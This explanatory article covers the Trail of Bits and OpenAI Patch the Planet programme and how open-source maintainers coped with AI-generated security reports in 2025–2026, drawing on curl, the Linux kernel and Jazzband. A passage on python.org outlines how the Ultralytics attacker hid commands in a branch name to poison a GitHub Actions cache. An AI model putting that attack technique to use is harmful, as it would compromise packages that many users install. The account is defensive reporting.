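# Benjamin Samuels of Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet and open source's divided response to AI

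## The episode, the people in it and the background

Patch the Planet is a joint programme of the security firm Trail of Bits and the AI company OpenAI. Its engineers use AI to look for bugs in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, and help the software's maintainers fix them. On 2 September 2026 the technology site Hackaday published a conversation about the programme as episode 880 of the podcast *FLOSS Weekly*, titled "The Two Wolves". Jonathan Bennett hosted Benjamin Samuels of Trail of Bits. The podcast service Mofibo lists the running time as an hour and six minutes.

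Bennett (2026), in *FLOSS Weekly Episode 880*, introduced Patch the Planet as a way to help open-source projects with "the fallout from AI coding and vulnerability research". He then asked prospective listeners what "unexpected dichotomy" lies behind the polarised response to large language models (LLMs), and what future open source has in the age of AI. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write and analyse both prose and code. The show usually advertises itself with a pair of questions, as Bennett (2026) did in *FLOSS Weekly Episode 872* for a conversation about a Bitcoin court case. The wording is therefore the host's, and the description alone doesn't show that Samuels used the phrase "unexpected dichotomy".

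FLOSS stands for "free, libre and open source software", and Bennett interviews people from that world every Wednesday. According to FLOSS Weekly's *Episode 864 transcript* (2026) and the listings beside it, his guests in February 2026 included the writer of a free book on the Linux command line and two people from a project for recording university lectures. The show began long before the present argument about AI and had run for more than 750 episodes when TWiT, its former producer, announced the move to Hackaday. Samuels was therefore talking to people who write and maintain open-source code, or at least care about it, many of whom already had a view of LLMs.

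### Samuels and his firm

Samuels mainly works on blockchain security rather than the libraries that Patch the Planet covers. Trail of Bits lists him among its eight leaders as Engineering Director, Blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner, and a smart contract is a program that runs on one and often controls money. The blockchain team reviews smart contracts for flaws, along with the software of the computers that keep the ledger. According to Trail of Bits' *Blockchain*, the team has completed 443 public engagements, totaling 2,035 person-weeks, for clients such as the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap.

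Samuels's earlier posts on the Trail of Bits blog give a fair idea of his previous work. He wrote a guide to when blockchain transactions become irreversible, and he introduced Attacknet, a tool built with the Ethereum Foundation that tests how blockchain software handles bad network conditions. In February 2025 he wrote about the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which he blamed on failures in how the company operated. His later posts cover LLMs. In November 2025 he released Slither-MCP, which lets a language model use Slither, the firm's program for analysing smart contracts, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its own reading of the code. Another post presents a plug-in for Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that labels the quantities in a program with their units and flags mismatches. In tests against real audit findings, it caught 93% of the known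 mismatches, compared with 50% for plain prompting.

Samuels's documented part in Patch the Planet is a Trail of Bits field report, *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*. It describes how an OpenAI security model set up a testing campaign against zlib, a widely used data compression library. He therefore saw at least one piece of the work first-hand, and he had been building LLM tools for security reviewers before the programme existed.

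Trail of Bits is a security research and consulting firm of just under a hundred people, founded in 2012. Clients pay it to examine their software and build security tools, and it publishes many of the resulting reports and tools. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run contests for software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities automatically. Trail of Bits took second place among the automated systems in 2016, and second place again in 2025, when it won $3 million.

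Trail of Bits also had experience with open source. Its online library of past work includes reviews of cURL (a tool and library for transferring data over the internet), the encryption library OpenSSL and the cryptography code of the programming language Go. Usually someone other than the maintainers paid, such as a foundation, a public fund or, in Go's case, Google. Patch the Planet has the same arrangement, with OpenAI paying.

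Trail of Bits has a stake in how people judge Patch the Planet. In *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI announced that it is "funding expert security researchers" to work with maintainers, and presented its newest security model and its code-scanning product. Participating projects receive subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's services. A day later Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, discussed the partnership in Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), an interview that was a paid placement, as its title indicates. Guido had also spent the previous year rebuilding the firm around AI. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, he says that he started with 5% of the staff behind him and 95% resisting, and that a year later reviewers working with AI were finding 200 bugs a week "on the right engagements".

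None of that makes Samuels's account wrong. Trail of Bits had worked on open source for years before OpenAI paid it to, and his plug-in for a competitor's model suggests that he is not tied to one supplier. He is about as good a source as there is on how the engineers worked, but the patches that maintainers accepted in public are better evidence of the programme's benefit than either company's claims.

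### How an open-source project runs

An open-source project is a collection of files with a history of every change. Many projects keep theirs on the website GitHub. Anyone can download the files, but only a few people, called maintainers, can change the official copy. They decide what goes into the project and keep it working, often without pay. They also answer questions, publish new versions and take the blame when something breaks. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers were responsible for more than 90% of the code added in a year.

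Outsiders contribute through pull requests. Somebody who wants to change the project copies it, edits the copy and asks the maintainers to accept the edits. The request shows the old and new lines side by side. Automated tests run on the changed version, and then a maintainer reads it to check whether the change does what its author says, whether it will break programs that depend on the old behaviour, and whether it is worth having. The maintainer may ask for corrections, sometimes through several rounds, before merging the change into the official copy or declining it. Maintainers must look after merged code for years, even if the contributor leaves the next day, so a change that took ten minutes to write can reasonably take an hour to review, and a maintainer may turn down code that works.

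These small groups have such reach because hardly anyone writes a program from scratch. A developer who needs to compress a file or open a secure connection picks up a library, a ready-made piece of code for that job, and the library usually relies on other libraries. Parker (2026), in *Supply Chain Attacks*, compares a modern app to Frankenstein's monster, a patchwork of libraries, development kits and other people's code. A company may ship a library that none of its engineers chose, because other code they did choose depends on it. A bug in that library is then a bug in the company's product and in every other product that contains it.

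A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Describing one publicly helps attackers as well as defenders, so finders usually follow a process called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, and the details stay private until a fix is ready or an agreed period, commonly 90 days, has run out. The time limit exists because some projects never respond. Trail of Bits reported two flaws in elliptic, a widely used JavaScript cryptography library, and one of them still had no fix after the 90 days.

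### One bug, from report to release

In an invented example, a small library called minical reads calendar invitations. Ana wrote it and works on it in the evenings. Tomas, a friend with a job elsewhere, reviews her changes. A mail program, a phone maker and a company that builds check-in screens for hotels all use minical.

In the file format that minical reads, each event title comes with a number giving its length. The library sets aside that much memory and copies the title in without checking that it fits. An attacker only has to send the victim an invitation that gives the title's length as, say, 40 characters but supplies 4,000. The extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. At best the mail program crashes, and at worst the computer runs instructions contained in the extra characters.

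A researcher notices this and must decide where to report it. A public post would be quickest but would show everyone how to cause the crash. Projects prefer different private channels. Those in Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) use GitHub's private advisories, mailing lists, private copies of the code or HackerOne, a commercial service for receiving vulnerability reports. Minical takes private advisories, so the researcher uses one to send Ana a description and a sample invitation that triggers the crash, and proposes a 90-day disclosure deadline.

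Ana now has to triage the report, which means working out whether it is new, real and serious. She searches earlier reports for the same flaw and finds none. She opens the sample file with the current version of minical, and minical crashes, so the report is not a false positive (a reported bug that turns out not to be one). She then has to judge whether an attacker could trigger the crash. If it happened only when the mail program itself called minical in a nonsensical way, the bug would need fixing, but not urgently. But a stranger can trigger it by email, so she rates it as serious.

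Outsiders often get this step wrong because the answer depends on the project's threat model, which sets out what the project promises to protect against and may not be clear from the code alone. In a comment that Trail of Bits published, one maintainer said other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

The fix is three lines of code that compare the stated length with the real one and reject the file if they differ. Ana writes it in a private copy of the project and adds the researcher's sample to the automated tests, so that they will catch the mistake if it returns. Tomas reviews the change as he would any pull request, except that nobody else can see it. He finds the same check missing from the code that reads the event's location, which the researcher had overlooked, and Ana fixes that too. The hotel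 company still uses version 2 of minical, but the project is now on version 3. The surrounding code has changed since version 2, so Ana has to adapt the fix by hand, which programmers call backporting.

Meanwhile she requests a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own entry and number. The number lets the mail program's developers, the phone maker and the makers of security scanners be sure they mean the same flaw, which matters once a bug has spread into products whose makers have never heard of each other.

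On the agreed day Ana merges the fix, releases updates to versions 2 and 3, and publishes an advisory with the CVE number and a thank-you to the researcher. The work has taken her perhaps four evenings. Real cases vary widely. Trail of Bits recounts, with some admiration, that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported problems within hours.

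Patch the Planet's engineers take over much of what Ana did in those evenings. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reproduce a bug, check it against the project's own documentation and threat model, discard duplicates and reassess its severity before a maintainer hears of it. They also write patches, but the maintainers choose which to accept and how to handle disclosure, so somebody in Tomas's position still has to read the code.

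Releasing the fix doesn't protect people who use minical until the products that contain minical are updated. Anyone can now compare the old version with the new one and see which check was missing, and an attacker can use this against any product that still contains the old code. The mail program's developers update within a day. The phone maker includes the fix in its next monthly update. The hotel company has lost track of what its screens contain and does nothing. Trail of Bits tracks each bug in the programme through five stages: reported, confirmed, fix written, patch open for review and merged into the official code. Ana's bug therefore counts as finished even though guests at the hotel are as exposed as before.

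## How AI changed the work of maintainers before June 2026

The researcher who reported the minical bug had to find the flaw and build a file that triggered it before Ana did any work. A bogus report took less effort, but it still had to look convincing, and few people bothered to write one. LLMs removed most of that effort. Anyone can now give a chatbot a project's source code, ask for a security problem and forward the answer without being able to tell whether it is true, but the maintainer still has to check it.

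Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, said in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that senders hadn't understood or verified the AI output in their reports, yet each report gave his team a couple of hours of work. Maintainers call this material "slop".

Pull requests have the same problem. In Talk Python's *AI Contributions and Maintainer Load in Open Source* (2026), Paolo Melchiorre, a director of the foundation behind the web framework Django, discussed a pull request from November 2025 that added 13,323 lines to the programming language OCaml. The contributor hadn't raised the idea with the maintainers first, and one of them eventually locked the discussion. Michael Kennedy, the programme's host, suggested as a rule of thumb that people should spend at least as long making a change as others spend reviewing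 it. Andreas Kling, who leads the browser project Ladybird, wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort, which maintainers could take as a sign of good faith.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a project receives two security reports a week, and three team members each spend an hour checking every report, for a total of six hours a week. If one report in six is real, the team spends 18 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability. Now suppose AI doubles the reports to four a week, and only one in 20 is real. The team then spends 12 hours a week checking, or 60 hours for each real vulnerability. If a sender needs five minutes to generate a report, generating all four takes 20 minutes.

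These numbers are close to what curl faced in mid-2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that every report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. He works on curl full time and could spare the time, but some of the others might have only three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could use up their time for the week.

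### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of real vulnerabilities. curl started one in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, or roughly $1,100 each. Stenberg had considered it a success. But a person with a chatbot could try for the same money repeatedly with almost no effort. HackerOne, the service curl used to receive reports, lowers the reputation of users whose reports a project rejects, but a newcomer could open another account.

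Some of the fake reports were elaborate. LWN, a news site covering Linux and open source, describes one that included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a program for examining other programs as they run. The function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was also invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

At first he tried to deter the senders. In a 2025 announcement that OSnews reproduced, he said the curl project would ask every reporter whether they had used AI and instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. He added that the project had not yet received one valid security report made with AI help.

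By July 2025 curl was receiving about two reports a week. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as AI slop, and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the remaining three-quarters or so were what he called "human slop", bad reports that he couldn't attribute to AI, though he often suspected it. So although quality had certainly fallen, AI's share of the decline was partly a guess.

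Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, considered charging a fee to submit a report, refundable if the report was good. That seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. Dropping the reward would put off skilled researchers as well as people hoping for easy money. He gave himself the rest of the year to decide.

In January 2026 Stenberg decided to drop cURL's bug bounty. He told the Swedish electronics site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the team had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea. It closed on 1 February. In the talk that LWN covered, Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that only one in 20 or 30 now did.

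Even then, AI was also helping curl. According to the same Swedish article, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Less than a year earlier, he had known of no valid AI-assisted security reports. Some of the difference came from specialists using the tools, because they check the output before sending it.

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. This was a mistake, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl security moves again*. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering money, and the reports it then received were much better.

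### Jazzband and the growth of GitHub

AI-generated pull requests damaged Jazzband, a cooperative that maintained 84 projects written in Python, in a different way. Every member could change the official code of its projects. Jannis Leidel had founded it more than ten years earlier to spare people the strain of maintaining software alone, and it had grown to 3,135 members. Projects that had passed through Jazzband had more than 150 million downloads a month.

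In *Sunsetting Jazzband*, Leidel (2026) announced on 14 March that he was winding Jazzband down. He blamed a "slopocalypse" of AI-generated pull requests and issues (public bug reports or requests). Jazzband let everyone who signed up merge changes, on the assumption that the worst a new member would do was merge the wrong one by accident. Leidel no longer felt able to give everyone that power. He wrote that only one AI-generated pull request in ten met project standards, but didn't explain where the figure came from.

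Most of Leidel's announcement is about older problems. Every project transfer and permission change went through him. Volunteers offered to help and then drifted away, and he blamed himself for not giving them a structure to work in. As early as 2017, people were asking whether Jazzband could last. In 2021 he presented a plan to find money and more managers, but almost none of it happened. Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators, was already taking over some of the projects. Melchiorre thinks AI sped up the collapse of a group already under strain, and Leidel's account supports him.

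Kennedy introduced the Talk Python episode by saying that activity on GitHub had risen roughly 12-fold in a few months. He was vaguer in the conversation itself, saying "something like 12 times" and then "I don't know". He was describing a graph that GitHub had published in April 2026 alongside an apology for outages.

GitHub (2026) gives no twelvefold figure in that statement. Vladimir Fedorov, its chief technology officer, presented three graphs, which peak at 90 million merged pull requests, 1.4 billion commits and 20 million new repositories a month. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit is one saved set of changes to them. Fedorov also wrote that GitHub began carrying out a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and that by February it saw a need to design for 30 times its present scale. Both figures are capacity targets, not measures of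 past growth.

Only commits had grown by close to 12 times. According to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2025), developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in 2025 and created 121 million repositories, or about 10 million a month. Both monthly figures had roughly doubled by the peak in 2026. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said there had been one billion commits in 2025 and there were now 275 million a week. At that pace, 2026 would end with 14 times as many commits as 2025. But a coding agent that saves its work after every small step can add dozens of commits without adding to what maintainers have to review.

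Most work on GitHub also happens in private repositories, which mostly belong to companies and teams and received 81.5% of contributions in 2025. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) reports that the number of changes and pull requests developers sent to public repositories in other economies rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026. That was the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020, but far less than a twelvefold increase.

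These figures don't show that maintainers were imagining the extra work. An average over millions of public repositories is weak evidence about the few well-known ones, and a count of merged pull requests leaves out those that maintainers read and declined, which include most slop. Discussion also may not have kept pace, since developers opened 20% more pull requests in 2025 than in 2024 while the number of comments on issues and pull requests hardly changed. GitHub has since let maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, or turn pull requests off. Individual projects' own counts are better evidence of what reached their maintainers, and in early 2026 several of those counts changed in the same way.

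### From false reports to real ones

On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." He dated the change to curl's return to HackerOne in March. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every reporter now used AI, which he could tell from the wording of the reports and from detailed duplicates that people working by hand would not have produced.

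The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went through the same change. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, described it in a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted. About two years before his comment, the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week. Over the next year that rose to about ten, and the increase was all slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope.

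Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, put the turning point at about the end of February. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said in late March, in The Register's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. He didn't know what had happened, but said that security teams across open source were seeing the same thing. Stenberg asked his followers on Mastodon and heard the same from people at more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific, and people overwhelmed by reports were probably the most likely to answer. But the kernel and curl keep separate counts, which together place the change in the first three months of 2026, with the clearest improvement in quality around the beginning of March.

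Better AI tools explain why reports to the kernel improved in the same few weeks as reports to curl, and why curl received more reports after it ended its bounty. Ending the bounty may well have driven away people who only wanted the money, but it explains neither change, so it can't be the main cause of the improvement. Nobody can say which tools were responsible, because reporters rarely name them.

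The better reports had been arriving for at least a month when, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most famous possible explanation for them. People must therefore have been finding the bugs with tools already on sale. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, and offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation.

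Stenberg accepted the offer, and after weeks of delay somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl for him. He described the result in a post collected in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). The report of 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, almost all correctly. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

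His verdict is fair for curl, but curl was an unusually hard test. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, and they had found the easy bugs first. Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos might do better elsewhere. He also stressed that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and that a project that had never used one would probably find a huge number.

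### The cost of real reports

Maintainers who complain about "AI reports" may mean false ones or real ones, and the remedies differ. A team can reduce false reports by banning their senders, removing the reward or asking for better evidence, but somebody still has to fix the real vulnerabilities. The earlier invented project shows how a team's week changes if each real vulnerability also takes eight hours to repair and announce.

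| Invented project | Reports a week | Share real | Hours checking | Hours repairing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 in 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Flood of false reports | 4 | 1 in 20 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Flood of real reports | 8 | 1 in 6 | 24 | 11 | 35 |

In the last row the reports are as good as they were before AI, and the team has four times as much to do.

By late May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his days on them. "There's a tsunami coming over us and all we can do is swim," he said. For each real vulnerability, he went through much the same steps as Ana, and he also had to work out when the bug had entered the code. He already worked about 50 hours a week by choice, but now his wife was worried about his hours for the first time. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for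 the next release, a record for the project.

Stenberg could in theory have ignored the reports, but he felt responsible for software that he believes runs in some thirty billion installations. He also said that people at curl sell support to companies under contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. According to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), the team eventually stopped accepting security reports between 1 July and 3 August 2026 and called the pause the "summer of bliss".

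Even the "real" reports in this period usually described ordinary bugs or minor vulnerabilities. With a confirmation rate of 15–16%, about five reports in six did not describe a vulnerability. In the week to 11 April, for example, Stenberg's weekly email (2026) listed seven reports, of which one was confirmed. Most of the rest concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Later in the year, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) put the average share of "just a bug" reports in 2026 at about 43%. Together with the vulnerabilities, somewhat more than half of all reports were worth acting on. The vulnerabilities were also minor, and curl had not published one of high severity since October 2023.

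The kernel had similar trouble with bugs that people wrongly reported as security problems. In May, Tarreau proposed new documentation to separate these from real security bugs, explaining in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026) that most of what automated tools found belonged with the regular bugs. The distinction matters because security reports go to a small private list, while ordinary bugs go to the many people who maintain each part of the kernel.

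Duplicate reports made it worse, because different people were running the same tools on the same code and finding the same bugs, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decisions about it, complained in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a month ago. Duplicates also weaken the case for coordinated disclosure. If three researchers can find a bug on the same day, an attacker can find it too, so keeping it private for 90 days protects users less than it used to.

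### Maintainers who found AI useful

Several of the people who complained most about the volume were also enthusiastic about the tools. Stenberg wrote that AI analysers were significantly better at finding flaws than any older analysers, and curl uses AI alongside human reviewers to review its pull requests. Torvalds described a "love-hate relationship" with AI in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. He liked the technology but warned that small teams could burn out, especially when someone sends a bug report and never answers questions about it. By July he was telling kernel developers that AI was "clearly" useful and that anyone who objected could copy the code and start their own version, or leave.

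Willison, who maintains LLM, a tool for using language models from the command line, goes further. In autumn 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that the flood of AI-assisted pull requests was not a problem for him. He has an AI model pick out the most useful ones and treats each as a bug report with an example attached, sometimes writing his own fix instead of merging the one he was sent. One release, covering about two months of work, included fixes from 12 people, almost all of whom had used AI.

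His method would help other maintainers with pull requests, but he had an easier task than Stenberg. He had twelve contributors in two months, compared with a security report every day for Stenberg. He can also leave a pull request unread without exposing anyone to attack. The kernel, unlike most projects, had additional maintainers to call on.

Tarreau thought the pressure might ease because he suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. If so, the reports were clearing a long backlog and would eventually decline. In a reply on LWN titled *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) added that this would only work if projects checked new code just as hard before merging it. Somebody suggested to Stenberg that AI discoveries might level off within a few years, as they had with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs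 to see what breaks it.

Security disclosures had not levelled off by late August. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said then that the project had received about 20 through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. He was already using AI to sort them and draft fixes, but they still took up a huge amount of his time.

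## The launch of Patch the Planet and its first week

OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. Nine days later, curl, one of the first projects to take part, stopped accepting security reports for a month. In the announcement, OpenAI conceded much of what maintainers had been saying all year. It said the best AI models find real vulnerabilities but also "produce a high volume of false positives" that can add to a project's backlog. Its remedy was to put paid security engineers between the models and the maintainers.

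### Who pays and what projects receive

Patch the Planet is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative. On the day of the launch, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model available only to vetted users. The company also updated the plug-in for Codex Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and drafts repairs. More than two dozen security and consulting companies joined a partner programme that lets them use OpenAI's models in what they sell.

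OpenAI pays for the engineers and supplies the models, though neither company's announcement gives the amount. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, whom OpenAI described as the firm's entire security research organisation. HackerOne and Calif, a security research company, help with triage, disclosure and some of the searching.

Maintainers apply through a short online form. According to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a selected project gets a week of one engineer's time, patches as well as findings, and six months of ChatGPT Pro, a paid subscription to OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI also provides credits for running its models automatically, for instance to sort incoming reports, and may grant access to Codex Security. The offer doesn't include pay for the maintainers' time.

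Nineteen projects took part in the first week, and more than 30 had signed up by the launch. Besides curl, the first group included the programming languages Go and Python, the Python package index PyPI, and Sigstore, which developers use to sign software so others can check where it came from.

### From the model to the maintainer

Each engagement starts with a conversation in which the maintainers explain what help they want and where the engineer should send reports. The help may be patches, better automated tests or just a second opinion on suspected vulnerabilities. One participant liked being able to explain which parts of the code earlier security reviews had neglected. Go's maintainers asked only for bug reports, so Trail of Bits sent them no patches.

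The engineer then sets the model a goal and receives a list of suspected bugs. For minical, the invented calendar library, the list might contain the bug triggered by the overlong event title and a crash that happens only when the mail program calls minical in a nonsensical way. The engineer would conclude from minical's documentation that only the first is a security problem. Ana would receive one private report with a sample file and a proposed patch, and perhaps a note about an ordinary bug. This would save her an evening of triage and some of the repair work, but she would still have to do the review and the releases.

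The engineer's review separates Patch the Planet's reports from those that swamped curl in 2025. It also takes a skilled person's time for every finding, which limits how many projects the programme can reach.

### Counting the first week

Trail of Bits says it found hundreds of bugs in the first week. Its engineers filed 64 public pull requests and 51 public issues. By 22 June, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests (58%), and the other 27 were open. Of the issues, 19 had led to a fix and 32 were open.

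"Hundreds" is the least certain of these figures. Trail of Bits wrote of "discovered bugs". OpenAI made a stronger claim in its announcement of the programme, where it called them "security issues". In its Daybreak announcement the same day, it mentioned hundreds of issues "for review", which could include many false positives. OpenAI also listed flaws that its own staff and Calif had found in the Linux kernel, several browsers and other software, but those came from other Daybreak work and don't belong in the first-week total.

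The pull requests are easier to check, because Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of them.

| Project | Merged | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| RustCrypto (cryptography in the language Rust) | 10 | 4 |
| aiohttp | 8 | 0 |
| Python and python.org | 7 | 2 |
| go-jose (signed web tokens) and Let's Encrypt (website certificates) | 5 | 4 |
| NATS (messaging between programs) | 2 | 2 |
| pyca (cryptography in Python) | 2 | 4 |
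| freenginx (web server) | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 37 | 27 |

Project maintainers wrote nine of the 37 merged fixes themselves. Aiohttp's maintainers wrote all eight of that project's fixes after private reports from Trail of Bits, and a go-jose maintainer wrote the ninth. Trail of Bits labels these fixes correctly in its list, but it wrote in its announcement, "We showed up with the patches: 37 are already merged", which gives its engineers too much credit. Excluding those nine, maintainers had merged 28 of 55 pull requests, or 51%.

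Neither percentage is an acceptance rate. Every pull request on the list is merged or open, so either maintainers had declined none of them or Trail of Bits left out the ones they declined. An open pull request may be waiting for review. The maintainers also probably had more than a week to respond, since curl's turn ended around 5 June and the count dates from 22 June.

Go accounts for 18 of the 32 issues that were still open. In the other projects, 19 of 33 issues had led to a fix. Some bugs appear as both an issue and a pull request, so adding the 64 pull requests to the 51 issues would overstate the number of bugs. At NATS, for example, the engineers filed an issue about users who kept old permissions after an account update, and a pull request that corrected it.

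But the tally leaves out most of the private reports. curl received 22 findings, and at most two of them can be among the 51 public issues, because other projects account for at least 49. freenginx had merged none of the firm's pull requests but had closed five issues with a fix, so a low merge count doesn't necessarily mean a project ignored the findings.

A count like this can't show how much safer anyone is. Trail of Bits doesn't list severities, and the entries vary widely. One freenginx issue is about data overrunning the memory set aside for it, the same kind of mistake as minical's. One Go issue is that a function for creating certificates accepts a serial number of zero. The firm's work for PyPI included a clearer confirmation message for administrators. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions were "not even bug or security fixes", and the python.org work is a good example.

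### Eight fixes at aiohttp

The aiohttp bugs show what a well-prepared report can achieve. Programmers use the library to request and serve web pages, and Trail of Bits found problems in the code for both.

One bug concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website asks a visitor's software to store and send back, often to prove that the visitor has logged in. A site can mark a cookie as host-only, so that it goes back to example.com but not to blog.example.com, which someone else may run. aiohttp lost the host-only mark when a program saved its cookies to disk and loaded them again, so the blog could receive a login cookie meant for the main site.

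Another flaw involved digest authentication, in which a server sends a challenge and the client replies with a value calculated from the challenge and the password. If a server redirected aiohttp to a different site, aiohttp could answer that site's challenge too. Other flaws let an attacker use up memory, because aiohttp checked certain size limits only after storing the attacker's data. The remaining fixes included a cap on the number of requests waiting on one connection.

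The maintainers merged seven of the eight fixes within a five-hour period. On 9 June, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in aiohttp* advised users to install the update, so the update was available about two weeks before Trail of Bits described the flaws in its announcement.

The flaws were real, but most users were probably in little danger from the two best documented ones. OSV's *GHSA-2fqr-mr3j-6wp8* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the cookie bug 1.3 out of 10 (low) under version 4 of CVSS, the standard scoring system. *CVE-2026-54279* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the same score alongside a 7.5 (high) under version 3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2109* (2026) rates the digest bug 6.1 (medium) and adds that an attacker would probably need a second flaw on the target site to cause the redirect.

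Bugs are a poor unit of measurement when the same bug can be trivial on one scale and serious on another. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl's team "basically don't believe in CVSS scoring". The team picks one of four severity levels instead.

The aiohttp case is good evidence for the quality of the firm's reports, since the maintainers quickly accepted every finding in the cluster that Trail of Bits describes. The maintainers wrote every fix themselves, so the case doesn't show how good the firm's patches are. The quick response also depended on the maintainers being free that day. A single maintainer with three spare hours a week could have received the same eight reports and still been working on them a month later.

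### Checks in Python's release process

At python.org, the firm's engineers wrote much of the code themselves, and most of it dealt with how new versions of Python reach the public. People download Python there, so an attacker who could replace a file or change where a link led could reach many computers without finding a bug in Python itself.

Projects on GitHub commonly automate testing and publishing with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts when a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening a pull request. Attackers can exploit these scripts. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) describes one such attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the project and hid commands in the name of the branch that held the changes. One of the project's scripts inserted that name into a command and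 ran it, which let the attacker plant material in a cache of files that later jobs reuse.

When the real publishing script next ran, it took files from the cache, built a package containing a cryptocurrency miner, and uploaded it to PyPI as an official release. The attacker had also stolen a password-like token and used it to upload two more malicious versions directly. The project had fixed the mistake months earlier, but somebody reintroduced it ten days after the public warning.

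zizmor, a program by William Woodruff that Trail of Bits describes as its own, reads such scripts and flags dangerous patterns. At python.org the engineers fixed everything it found and then added it to the automated checks, so that it will examine future changes too. The Ultralytics case suggests that the second step matters more, because a one-off repair there lasted less than two weeks.

The other merged changes dealt with how the site records and publishes files. A command for bulk-deleting one release's files could also delete files outside that release, so the engineers restricted it. An upload script could finish after failing to record some files, and it now stops with an error when that happens. The site also applies stricter checks to the web addresses that accompany release files.

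Two changes were still waiting for review on 22 June. One puts quotation marks around text that a release script inserts into commands on another computer, which prevents the kind of mistake that the Ultralytics attacker exploited. The other makes sure Python's Windows downloads include a software bill of materials, a list of their components.

Nobody has shown that an attacker used any of these weaknesses, so the benefit is hard to measure. But a check that runs on every change continues to help after the engineer's week ends. Guido said in his sponsored interview with Risky Bulletin that the firm spent as much time on development processes and software design as on individual bugs.

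### "The easy part" and advice on triage

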